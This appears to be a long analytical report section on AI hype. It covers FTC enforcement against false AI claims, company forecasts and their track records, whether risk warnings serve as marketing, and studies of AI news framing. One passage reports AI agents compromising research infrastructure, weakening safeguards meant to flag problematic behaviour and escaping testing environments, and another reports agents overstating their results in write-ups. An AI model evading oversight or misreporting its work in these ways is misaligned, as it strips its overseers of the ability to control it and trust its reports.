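FBA Machine sold online shops supposedly run with AI-powered software. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that its customers had lost more than $15 million, and a court entered a $15.7 million judgment against the company but suspended part of it. Cases like this are mainly about false promises of profit, and the AI claims made an old type of scheme sound new.

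Individuals risk more than companies do, because they can go to prison. Saniger faces up to 20 years on each of two charges. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, was sentenced to a year and a day for accounting fraud. The SEC had also accused Kubient of telling investors that its AI prevented about 300 percent more advertising fraud than competing products, although the company had no data to support the claim.

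### How many cases the FTC has brought

Law firms give very different counts of these cases. DLA Piper counts the Cox case as the thirteenth since 2024. Fleischaker writes that the FTC began "more than a dozen" cases in 2025 alone. In August 2025, Atleson counted at least 13 since 2023, including cases about automated tools other than AI.

The FTC publishes no official total, but readers can check these figures against its announcements and case lists. The table includes cases in which the agency challenged a claim about AI, plus Rytr, which the FTC grouped with them. The three Cox complaints count as one case.

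| Year filed | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | FBA Machine, NGL Labs, DoNotPay, Rytr, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, Evolv, IntelliVision | 8 |
| 2025 | accessiBe, Workado, Air AI | 3 |
| 2026 | Cox Media Group and its two partners | 1 |

That makes at least 12 cases since the start of 2024, or 11 without Rytr, so DLA Piper's total of 13 is about right. The firm does not list its cases, but the difference may be Growth Cave, an FTC case against sellers of business opportunities who also promoted AI software.

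Fleischaker's figure for 2025 is far too high. It is close to the totals for several years combined, so it is probably a running total mistaken for a single year's.

Even the FTC's own documents differ slightly in how they list its AI cases. Its January 2025 summary includes Automators, another seller of online shops, in the 2024 campaign called Operation AI Comply, but the campaign's announcement describes it as an earlier case. The summary also leaves out accessiBe, which the agency had charged two weeks before over claims about a tool for making websites accessible to disabled people.

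## Company forecasts and warnings of danger

Regulators can rarely act against a forecast, so people usually have to judge forecasts for themselves. Companies also tend to mix forecasts with descriptions of what their systems do now and warnings about what might go wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. According to The Decoder, Anthropic stressed that this had not been fully achieved but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

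That short statement contains three claims, and each needs different evidence. Tests and work records can show whether a system designs its own successor today. To claim that it could do so soon, a company needs a trend or mechanism that points that way, and its past forecasts help readers decide how far to trust the new one. To claim that institutions should prepare, the company needs to explain how the harm would come about and, ideally, cite cases in which something similar has begun to happen.

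### The Erdős problems

OpenAI got a claim about its model's present abilities badly wrong in October 2025, though such claims should be the easiest to get right. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, lists on a website. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, had helped to search for forgotten solutions with GPT-5, the company's newest model. As eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts, Sellke posted that the search had produced solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and "significant partial progress" on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", although the search had been for solutions that already existed.

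Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on the website only means that Bloom is unaware of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. The Decoder notes that the wording of Weil's post made it sound as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. Weil deleted the post, which other OpenAI researchers had echoed.

Weil may have misread a colleague's post in good faith, but the claim was still inflated. A problem "listed as open" is not necessarily "previously unsolved", and Weil could have asked Sellke what the model had found.

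Some critics then went too far the other way. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account the model had found references, so OpenAI's staff had presented old results as new. Olson also treated the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". One false post is poor evidence about what a company's models will be able to do, though it is good evidence about how carefully the company checks its announcements. The model's search was also useful, because it found papers that the keeper of the list had missed. In the following months AI tools helped mathematicians move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly through searches of this kind.

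Less than a year later, AI did solve famous open problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October AI had solved hundreds more open problems.

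A company that claims to have solved an open problem must show that its proof is correct and that nobody had published one before. A computer check covers only correctness. The ten Erdős solutions were real proofs and could have passed such a check, but Weil's claim would still have been false because they had already been published. Novelty is much easier to establish for a Millennium problem, because so many mathematicians follow it that an earlier solution is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

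### The "automated research intern"

Claims about a system's general usefulness at work are harder to check. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. By "intern" it meant a system that handles clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

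Much of the evidence concerned how heavily OpenAI's staff used AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. For each day of human work, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. These figures show that researchers found the agents worth running, but they don't measure how often the agents succeeded.

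To estimate success rates, OpenAI had another AI system classify the results of tasks whose outcome it could establish. The rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Fortune's (2026) report on the announcement included this caveat.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's estimates, published in November, of how often agents succeeded without human intervention.

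| Time a person would need | Success without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for watching training runs for problems to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models, between August and mid-October. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do, so the rise since March may not be due only to improvement in the agents.

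These figures do not contradict the September claim, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. The phrase "a few days" is doubtful, however, because the longest tasks in OpenAI's written findings take four to eight hours. If a three-day task consisted of three independent eight-hour parts, and an agent completed each part unaided 35 percent of the time, it would complete the whole task unaided about 4 percent of the time (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35). This model is crude, since an agent can try again and a supervisor can correct it between parts, but it suggests that success on long tasks would depend heavily on the supervisor.

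OpenAI may have better results for longer tasks, but on the evidence it has described, the claim is fair for supervised work lasting hours and inflated for work lasting days. The definition also does not support the everyday meaning of "intern." People who picture a human trainee will probably expect fairly even ability across a job, and a range from 25 to 79 percent is very uneven.

Doing a well-defined task is also different from having a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI can invent a training method. The researchers asked agents to find a method that worked as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used models that had not been trained on the paper that introduced it. The best attempt achieved 15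 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups overstated their results, so a company that counted successes from its agents' reports would unintentionally publish inflated figures. OpenAI reduced this danger by counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

The Epoch test does not refute the claim about an intern, since few people expect interns to invent training methods. It bears more on OpenAI's next goal, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The test is also narrow, because it compares the agents with a single human invention. The AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result in a separate experiment, in which agents worked on a research problem without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, though some models chose and ran their experiments much better than others.

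*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities. A high rank on an index is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace staff.

All these results will date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Unless progress stops, anyone who in 2028 cites Epoch's 15 percent as a fact about "AI" will be understating what AI can do.

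### Whose forecasts were too low

Todd, a writer, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and in October 2026 checked what various groups had predicted about AI progress. Most had expected too little, although people often assume that forecasts of rapid progress are hype. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress.

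| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
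| Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

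Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Todd also gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two main reasons for these personal errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often guessed halfway between the faster trend and a return to the slower one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misread low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent looks tiny on a chart, but on a trend of steady doubling it is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

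According to Todd, company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. Eighteen months is three times as long as they forecast, so "a little" understates the error. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI surpassing humans within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent for 2025, though they considered this a worse measure. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had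 the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

Which forecasts a scorer chooses strongly affects the result. Todd used forecasts from one of Todd's own earlier articles, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025, the researchers' survey and *AI 2027*. Most of the questions concern test scores and revenue, which have grown especially fast. The questions also overlap, so a single unexpected speed-up would make nearly all the forecasts look too low at once. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

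How far ahead a forecast looks also affects its accuracy. Epoch AI compared predictions for 2025 with that year's results and found the median forecast mostly good. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40 percent and the best score was 40.7. On Cybench, a test of computer-security skills, they were 20 points too low. Epoch AI also judged them "fairly close" on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where they predicted 60 percent and the score was first reported as 66.3. It later corrected that score to 72.6 percent, which doubled the error. Even so, forecasters looking one year ahead did far better than researchers guessing dates decades away.

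A website that scores only famous predictions gives a very different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the "loudest" public forecasts. By August 2026 five had been settled, and only one had come true: that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included predictions by three company leaders:

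- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025
- Sam Altman of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Elon Musk, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025

Loud forecasts tend to be extreme, and extreme forecasts fail more often, so the one-in-five success rate does not apply to company forecasts in general. The website also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, whereas Todd would call it slightly optimistic. The website's strict scoring is more useful to an investor who needs returns by a certain date. A government preparing for the effects of AI may care less about a year's delay than about whether the prediction comes true at all.

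Sceptics make bad forecasts as well. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success does not prove that his forecast was well founded, but Marcus was also making a strong claim about the future, and the evidence did not support such certainty in the month when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

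Luu checked the predictions of Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" that was turning to AI because it did not know how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit from $69 billion to $83 billion. These figures contradict Zitron's prediction of decline, though they do not show that AI caused the growth.

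These scores show that dismissing every bold company forecast as sales talk would have led to worse predictions than accepting most of them but assuming a delay. They don't directly show whether a forecast was inflated, because that depends on the evidence the forecaster had at the time.

### Do companies advertise danger?

Many critics think that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. Set out in full, the argument runs:

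1. AI companies gain when investors, customers and governments believe that their systems are powerful.
2. A warning that a system might escape control or kill everyone makes it sound powerful.
3. The companies therefore have a motive to give such warnings, whether or not the danger is real.
4. The warnings have no better explanation or support than this motive.
5. People should therefore not believe them.

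*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this criticism. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment and lets a small group of executives dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. Some critics add that such talk distracts people from present harms, a claim discussed in the section on public perception.

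The first premise is plainly true, since a company's value depends on what people expect of its products. The second is less certain. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings became more common. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused the growth. They suggest that ChatGPT's success attracted the money and that the resulting rush to build AI then raised fears. Warnings may still help a company sell its products or recruit staff, but nobody has shown how much.

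Warnings can also cost a company money, because regulators can use them to justify intervening and lawyers can quote them against the company. That may be why some executives play down danger. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, dismissed many predictions about AI as speculative and wanted people to focus on current problems. A company can profit from either message, so we cannot tell which one is wrong from the motive alone.

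A company's commercial motive for giving a warning makes the warning weaker evidence, but does not make it false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some danger is real. An independent expert would warn about it in 90 percent of cases where it was real and 30 percent where it was not. If the expert gives a warning, the reader should raise the estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 percent. If a company would give the warning in 90 percent of cases either way, because warnings help its sales, its warning is no evidence about the danger, and the estimate should stay at 20 percent rather than fall.

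The same caution applies to people outside the companies. Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI. This affiliation is a reason to check their reasoning, but not to reject it. Luu objects to sceptics who treat everybody who takes AI seriously as a self-interested liar, and reports no stake in AI companies beyond index funds and a few early investments.

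The fourth premise is the weakest, because researchers gave similar warnings before today's AI companies existed. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good suggested that a machine able to improve itself could soon far surpass human intelligence. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources to help it reach that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed both ideas in a 2014 book, a year before OpenAI was founded, so marketing by OpenAI or Anthropic cannot explain these arguments. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, announced in 2023 that he was leaving Google largely to speak freely about the danger, which is hard to explain as an effort to sell Google's products.

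In November 2025, El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, sixty years after Good made his argument, nobody had observed an AI system keep improving itself, act with strategic awareness of its own, or pursue lethal aims that its makers could not correct. El Louadi therefore considered extinction a speculative hypothesis, whereas job losses and the concentration of power were already visible.

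Events in 2026 weakened part of this case. On July 20 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also imposed a two-week pause on some training of its newest models intended for release, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October it reported that two internal agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments.

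These incidents support warnings that companies can lose control of their agents. They also make marketing a less likely explanation for the warnings, because few companies would invite a lawsuit to get publicity. They are much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction, which would require far more capable systems and a failure that nobody could reverse. A company would be exaggerating if it cited the incidents as proof that AI will probably kill everyone.

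El Louadi's point about self-improvement has held up better. El Louadi observed that human researchers had come up with every major advance in AI design, and in their 2026 tests Epoch AI and Prime Intellect still found agents poor at inventing methods. El Louadi's argument about diminishing returns was flawed even in 2025. It was based on the shrinking yearly gains on the MMLU exam questions, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores on MMLU cannot exceed 100 percent and the best models were already close to that limit, so the gains had to shrink however fast the models improved.

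### Commercial interest and regulation

The critics are right that companies choose how to present danger, as OpenAI's account of its safety measures shows. In August 2026 the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted where staff could run the model. The following week, the computing power used on Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, and this shift made up for about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI published these figures itself. Someone who heard only that the company had restricted its most powerful model for safety reasons would probably think it had given up much more than it did.

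Influence over regulation is a more serious concern. El Louadi argues that large companies escape competition and privacy laws by presenting themselves as the only credible authorities on safety. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives are not alone in the debate, since academics, politicians and people from civil society also signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk, published in 2023. This reply is weak because the people who signed do not all have the same influence. A professor does not have a company's lobbyists or its access to unreleased models.

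The rules that AI companies ask for can also benefit them. OpenAI wants a law requiring AI companies to track publicly how much their systems are helping to build better ones. It already publishes such figures, so the requirement would be less of a burden for it than for a competitor that does not, and its choice of measures might become the standard. The proposal may still be a good one, and lawmakers can accept that a danger is real without letting the companies that warn of it write the rules.

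A warning is easier to judge if it is specific. If a company warns that its model may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks and publishes its test results, other experts can examine them. They can't evaluate the claim that AI could end humanity unless the speaker explains how it could happen, how likely it is and what the evidence is. When a company has detailed results but gives only a vague warning, it is reasonable to suspect marketing.

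### Underclaiming and safety work

If companies sometimes exaggerate both AI's power and its danger, researchers may be tempted to respond by emphasising its failures. Bowman warned against this in 2021, arguing that researchers who understate AI's abilities lose credibility and so find it harder to win support for addressing present harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants. Bowman also argued that understating these abilities leaves society less prepared for much more capable systems, since people have little reason to prepare for abilities that experts dismiss.

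Later events support Bowman's view that experts can underestimate progress. The researchers' median guess for a major mathematical discovery was 2054, but one came less than two years after the survey. A government or university that relied on that guess would have seen no hurry to plan for such a discovery. Safety research also appears to be behind. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and could not assume that safety work would keep pace.

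The link between underclaiming and poor preparation is less clear. OpenAI's leaders had expected rapid progress for years, so academic underclaiming can hardly explain why their own safeguards failed in July. Competition between companies is a more likely reason. Underclaiming could better explain slow preparation in universities and governments, but no study has measured its effect there. Forecasters can also guess too low without anyone misleading them, as Todd did by giving too much weight to the slower trend.

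Overclaiming damages credibility too. Anyone who remembered Weil's post about the Erdős problems had good reason to doubt OpenAI's next announcement about mathematics, even if it was true. Bowman taught at New York University when the paper appeared and later joined Anthropic, so a critic might see a commercial interest in the argument. That would be a reason to check the evidence, as it is with the warnings of danger.

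Bowman advised researchers who report a failure to state which system failed, when it was current and whether newer systems do better. Owen and Bye come close to following this advice in their report on the invention test. They describe their results as early, name the human method that the agents had to match, and answer the question in their title with "Not yet".

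## How news reporting frames AI

Most people hear about companies' forecasts and warnings from journalists, who choose which claims to repeat, whom to quote and how much doubt to add. Researchers seem to disagree about AI news. Some find that the industry leads the coverage, while others find that the coverage is cautious or even negative.

The best-known evidence of industry influence on AI reporting is *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018), which examined eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 33 percent of the sources came from industry. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles worked in commercial technology.

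More recent studies have found caution in news coverage of AI. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen found more talk of disappointed hopes than of grand promises in three US newspapers. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil and found a more critical approach than people had assumed. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) found that North American news draws cautionary lessons about AI more often than news from China, India or the Middle East does.

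*AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2025) analysed online news from 26 African countries. *Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) looked at stories about AI in Danish companies. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* measured the tone of more than 20,000 headlines.

| Study | Outlets and sample | Period covered | What the researchers coded | Main result |
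|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British news outlets | Eight months, published in 2018 | Subject, sources | Nearly 60% on industry products and announcements; 33% of sources from industry |
| *Disappointment or hype?* | New York Times, Washington Post, Wall Street Journal; 208 articles | July 2021 – June 2022 | Benefits and costs, sources, hype and disappointment | 46% mostly benefits, 37% mostly costs; more disappointment than hype |
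| University of Manchester | New York Times, De Volkskrant, Folha de S.Paulo | June 2020 – September 2023 | How journalists discuss AI's future | AI appears unavoidable, but its course uncertain |
| Nkoala and colleagues | Online news from 26 African countries; 724 articles | June 2022 – December 2023 | Section, author, frequent words, appeals to readers | 36% in technology sections, 19% in business; 9% were press releases |
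| Barakat | New York Times | January – March 2024 | People quoted and mentioned | 67% of those quoted from commercial technology |
| Piper and Pearman | 12 English-language outlets in four regions; 8,924 AI articles and 4,000 others | January 2022 – September 2024 | Tone, moral of the story | 33% of North American AI articles negative, 13–15% elsewhere |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024 – July 2025 | Tone, subject | 18% positive, 5% negative |
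| Vestergaard and colleagues | Danish print media and two broadcasters' websites; 498 articles | 2025 | Tone of headline and subheading, subject | 47% positive, 32% neutral, 21% negative |

Publication dates can make this evidence look newer than it is. *Disappointment or hype?* appeared in January 2026, but its sample ends five months before ChatGPT's launch. Coverage had dipped at that point, after a peak in 2019 and before a surge in 2023. Magalhães and Smit's study period includes ChatGPT's first ten months. Piper and Pearman's ends in September 2024, two years before they published. Only the headline study and the Danish one include any of 2025.

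None of the eight studies covers the safety incidents and mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. Such events could quickly change the tone of news about AI. Journalists' habits, such as whom they call for comment, probably change more slowly, so the older studies are a better guide to those habits than to tone.

### Whom journalists quote

The industry's share of sources depends on what the researchers count. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* gives the British figure of 33 percent as a share of articles. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes it as a share of distinct sources. Nielsen's version fits better with the institute's other comparisons, in which industry had six times as many sources as government and nearly twice as many as universities.

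Barakat counted the people quoted, and only in one newspaper in another country, so the two figures don't show that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024. Barakat also doesn't say how many articles the sample contained. One covered a lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against a group that studies online hate, a case that seems only loosely connected with AI. A sample with many stories about technology companies would naturally quote many of their employees.

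In Barakat's examples, the newspaper called people from technology companies "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". In another article, it named the industry's experts but attributed warnings about jobs, disinformation and elections to unnamed "civil society groups and academics". A reader could easily conclude that only the people who build AI know what it can do, and that warnings from anyone else are uninformed.

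Counting articles gives a less lopsided result. In *Disappointment or hype?*, 155 of the 208 articles (75 percent) cited somebody from a company, but 134 (64 percent) cited a researcher or other expert without company ties. Only a quarter relied entirely on people with a stake in the product discussed, including university researchers developing it. The articles' tone differed sharply depending on which sources they used.

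| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This pattern suggests that sources influence the tone, but the subject of a story may explain much of it. A journalist covering a product launch calls the company, and one investigating a biased hiring program calls its critics. Either story could have the same tone with different sources. Journalists can also disagree with their sources. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38 percent of those in the New York Times emphasized costs, compared with 7 percent in the Wall Street Journal. Vicsek and colleagues read the critical articles closely and found that the journalists had added their own objections.

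### Tone depends on the subject

*Disappointment or hype?* describes the coverage as cautious. The wording was cautious, but more of the articles it studied emphasized benefits than costs. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor disappointment, but disappointment was more common than grand promises and sometimes ran through a whole article. Grand promises usually took up a sentence or two and were connected with people from the industry.

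The choice of newspapers also affects the result. The Wall Street Journal supplied 100 of the 208 articles and was the most favorable. Benefits dominated in 58 percent of its articles and costs in 27 percent, compared with 29 and 50 percent at the Washington Post. If the three newspapers had equal weight, benefits would dominate in 42 percent of articles and costs in 40 percent.

Danish coverage has the same contrast between business and general news. In trade magazines and similar publications, 54 percent of headlines about AI in companies were positive and 11 percent negative, compared with 38 percent positive and 34 percent negative in the national media. Seventy-two percent of stories about costs, productivity and financial results were positive, while stories about regulation tended to be negative. Piper and Pearman found a similar split in North America, where AI stories connected with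 politics were the most negative and those about healthcare, finance and computer chips were generally more positive.

A negative headline is not always critical of AI. Vestergaard and colleagues coded "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry" as negative, although it appears to mean that builders lose money by not using robots. They also coded as negative 78 percent of the 27 articles about companies that used little or no AI, which is about 21 of the study's 107 negative articles. They note that such coverage largely portrays these companies as slow or threatened. Many of these articles may have been arguments for companies to adopt AI.

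The three Danish coders also found it hard to agree on tone. In a first trial on ten articles, all three agreed on the tone of only a quarter of the relevant ones. They agreed more often after reducing the tone categories from five to three, but they tested the new categories on the same ten articles, which they had already discussed.

Researchers have cited the same study as evidence for seemingly opposite conclusions. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2024) examined coverage in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. Nkoala and colleagues cite its finding that coverage became more critical in the mid-2010s as evidence that the news is pessimistic about AI. Vicsek and colleagues cite it as evidence that English-language media mostly presented AI's benefits before ChatGPT. Both can be right, since coverage can become more critical and still be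 mostly favorable.

### Is North American news negative about everything?

Piper and Pearman suggest that the caution in North American AI news has little to do with AI. They had two language models write a moral for each article and reduce it to keywords. Words such as "risk", "privacy" and "responsibility" counted as caution, and words such as "progress" and "efficiency" counted as innovation. North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions. The gap shrank to 5 points when they adjusted for how negative the articles were.

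They also scored 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. In North America, 41 percent of these were negative, compared with 33 percent of the articles about AI. North American news therefore seemed more negative in general than news from elsewhere, but slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

Piper and Pearman's instructions to the models weaken this conclusion, because they asked how the story represented AI, not how negative the story was overall. The comparison articles came from the same search for "AI", so many probably mentioned it only in passing. A negative score could come from one unfavorable remark about AI in an article about something else, which is weak evidence of the general mood of the news.

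Stories that present AI badly usually also have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for negative portrayal removes much of the caution too, whatever caused it. Piper and Pearman may still be right about North American news, but a random sample of all news, scored for overall tone, would be a better test.

### African news

Nkoala and colleagues found that many articles about AI in African outlets came from elsewhere. The French news agency AFP supplied 15 percent, and Research Snipers, a technology news provider, supplied 13 percent. Another 9 percent were press releases, so some of the exaggeration that begins in press offices could reach readers without a journalist editing it. The articles named Google and Microsoft more often than any other companies, and used "Africa" and "African" less than the researchers expected.

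The study's figures do not support its abstract's claim that "Western authors dominate coverage". Western news organisations and journalists wrote 26 percent of the articles, while African journalists, news organisations and content creators wrote at least 29 percent. Western influence may still be larger than the 26 percent suggests, because African journalists also report on Western companies.

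The sample does not show what a typical African reader saw either. Nigeria and South Africa published 73 percent of the 7,699 articles with AI in the headline, but the researchers took only 100 from each so that smaller countries would count. That was a sensible way to study variety across the continent, but the study's percentages describe a deliberately balanced collection, in which Uganda's 146 articles could outweigh Nigeria's 2,749.

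In a close reading, Nkoala and colleagues found hopeful articles about AI "revolutionising agriculture", fearful ones about job losses, and practical ones that explained both uses and risks. They consider the hopeful articles dominant but argue that all three kinds contribute to hype, because even neutral explanations drive interest in AI. This definition is so broad that almost any article about AI would count as hype.

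### How both findings can be true

An article's share of industry sources, its tone and its accuracy are separate measures. For example, a newspaper might report OpenAI's account of how its agents weakened safeguards and quote only OpenAI's staff. A researcher who counts sources would call the story industry-led, and one who rates tone would call it negative, but every sentence could be accurate.

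The studies also agree more than their titles suggest. Vicsek and colleagues describe the coverage they sampled as cautious, but found company sources in three-quarters of it. Magalhães and Smit reject the idea that journalists have systematically hyped AI. But Magalhães adds, much as Brennen and Nielsen might, that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists "have ended up serving the interests of Big Tech".

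Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "hype" means. Vicsek and colleagues reserve the word for very positive expectations combined with growing media attention, so a frightening prediction does not count. Nkoala and colleagues include hope, fear and neutral explanation, so the same newspaper could be hyping AI under one definition but not the other.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times, which found that concern about losing control of AI and hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare both increased. A single average of positive and negative articles would not show that both had grown.

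The evidence that industry influences which subjects and sources appear in AI coverage is stronger than the evidence for any claim about the coverage's tone. Nielsen cites a review by Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive evaluations and an economic framing. Most of that research predates the boom in coverage of chatbots, but the large headline study of 2024–25 also found more than three positive headlines for every negative one. Over three-quarters of the headlines were neutral, which doesn't fit complaints that journalists promote AI or that they focus too much on killer robots.

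### Checking the news against the technology

None of the studies in the table compares what journalists wrote with what AI systems could do at the time. Vicsek and colleagues recorded that 57 percent of articles mentioned AI working well and 53 percent mentioned its shortcomings, but not whether the systems actually worked well. Without that comparison, the studies can't show how often AI news contains inflated claims, because a very positive article may fit the evidence and a balanced one may exaggerate both the benefits and the risks.

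Vestergaard and colleagues come closest to such a check by comparing the Danish coverage with a survey by Dansk Erhverv, a business organisation. Among its members that used AI, 73 percent said it had made them more efficient, but only 27 percent said it had directly improved revenue or earnings. A third of the articles were about companies' strategies and market position, while about 12 percent were mainly about costs, productivity or financial results. The researchers ask whether journalists report ambitions too often and documented results too rarely.

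The comparison raises a fair question about priorities, but it does not show that any article was wrong. A newspaper can describe a company's plan accurately whether or not the plan works. The survey also records managers' beliefs, and managers who chose to buy an AI system have a reason to think well of it.

A direct test would resemble the Cardiff research on health news. Coders would take each claim about an AI system, find the test results available on the day of publication, and judge whether the claim overstated or understated those results. They would also need to record which model each claim concerned, as Bowman advises. Stories about unreleased models would be the hardest to check, because often only the company has the results.

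### Do negative headlines attract readers?

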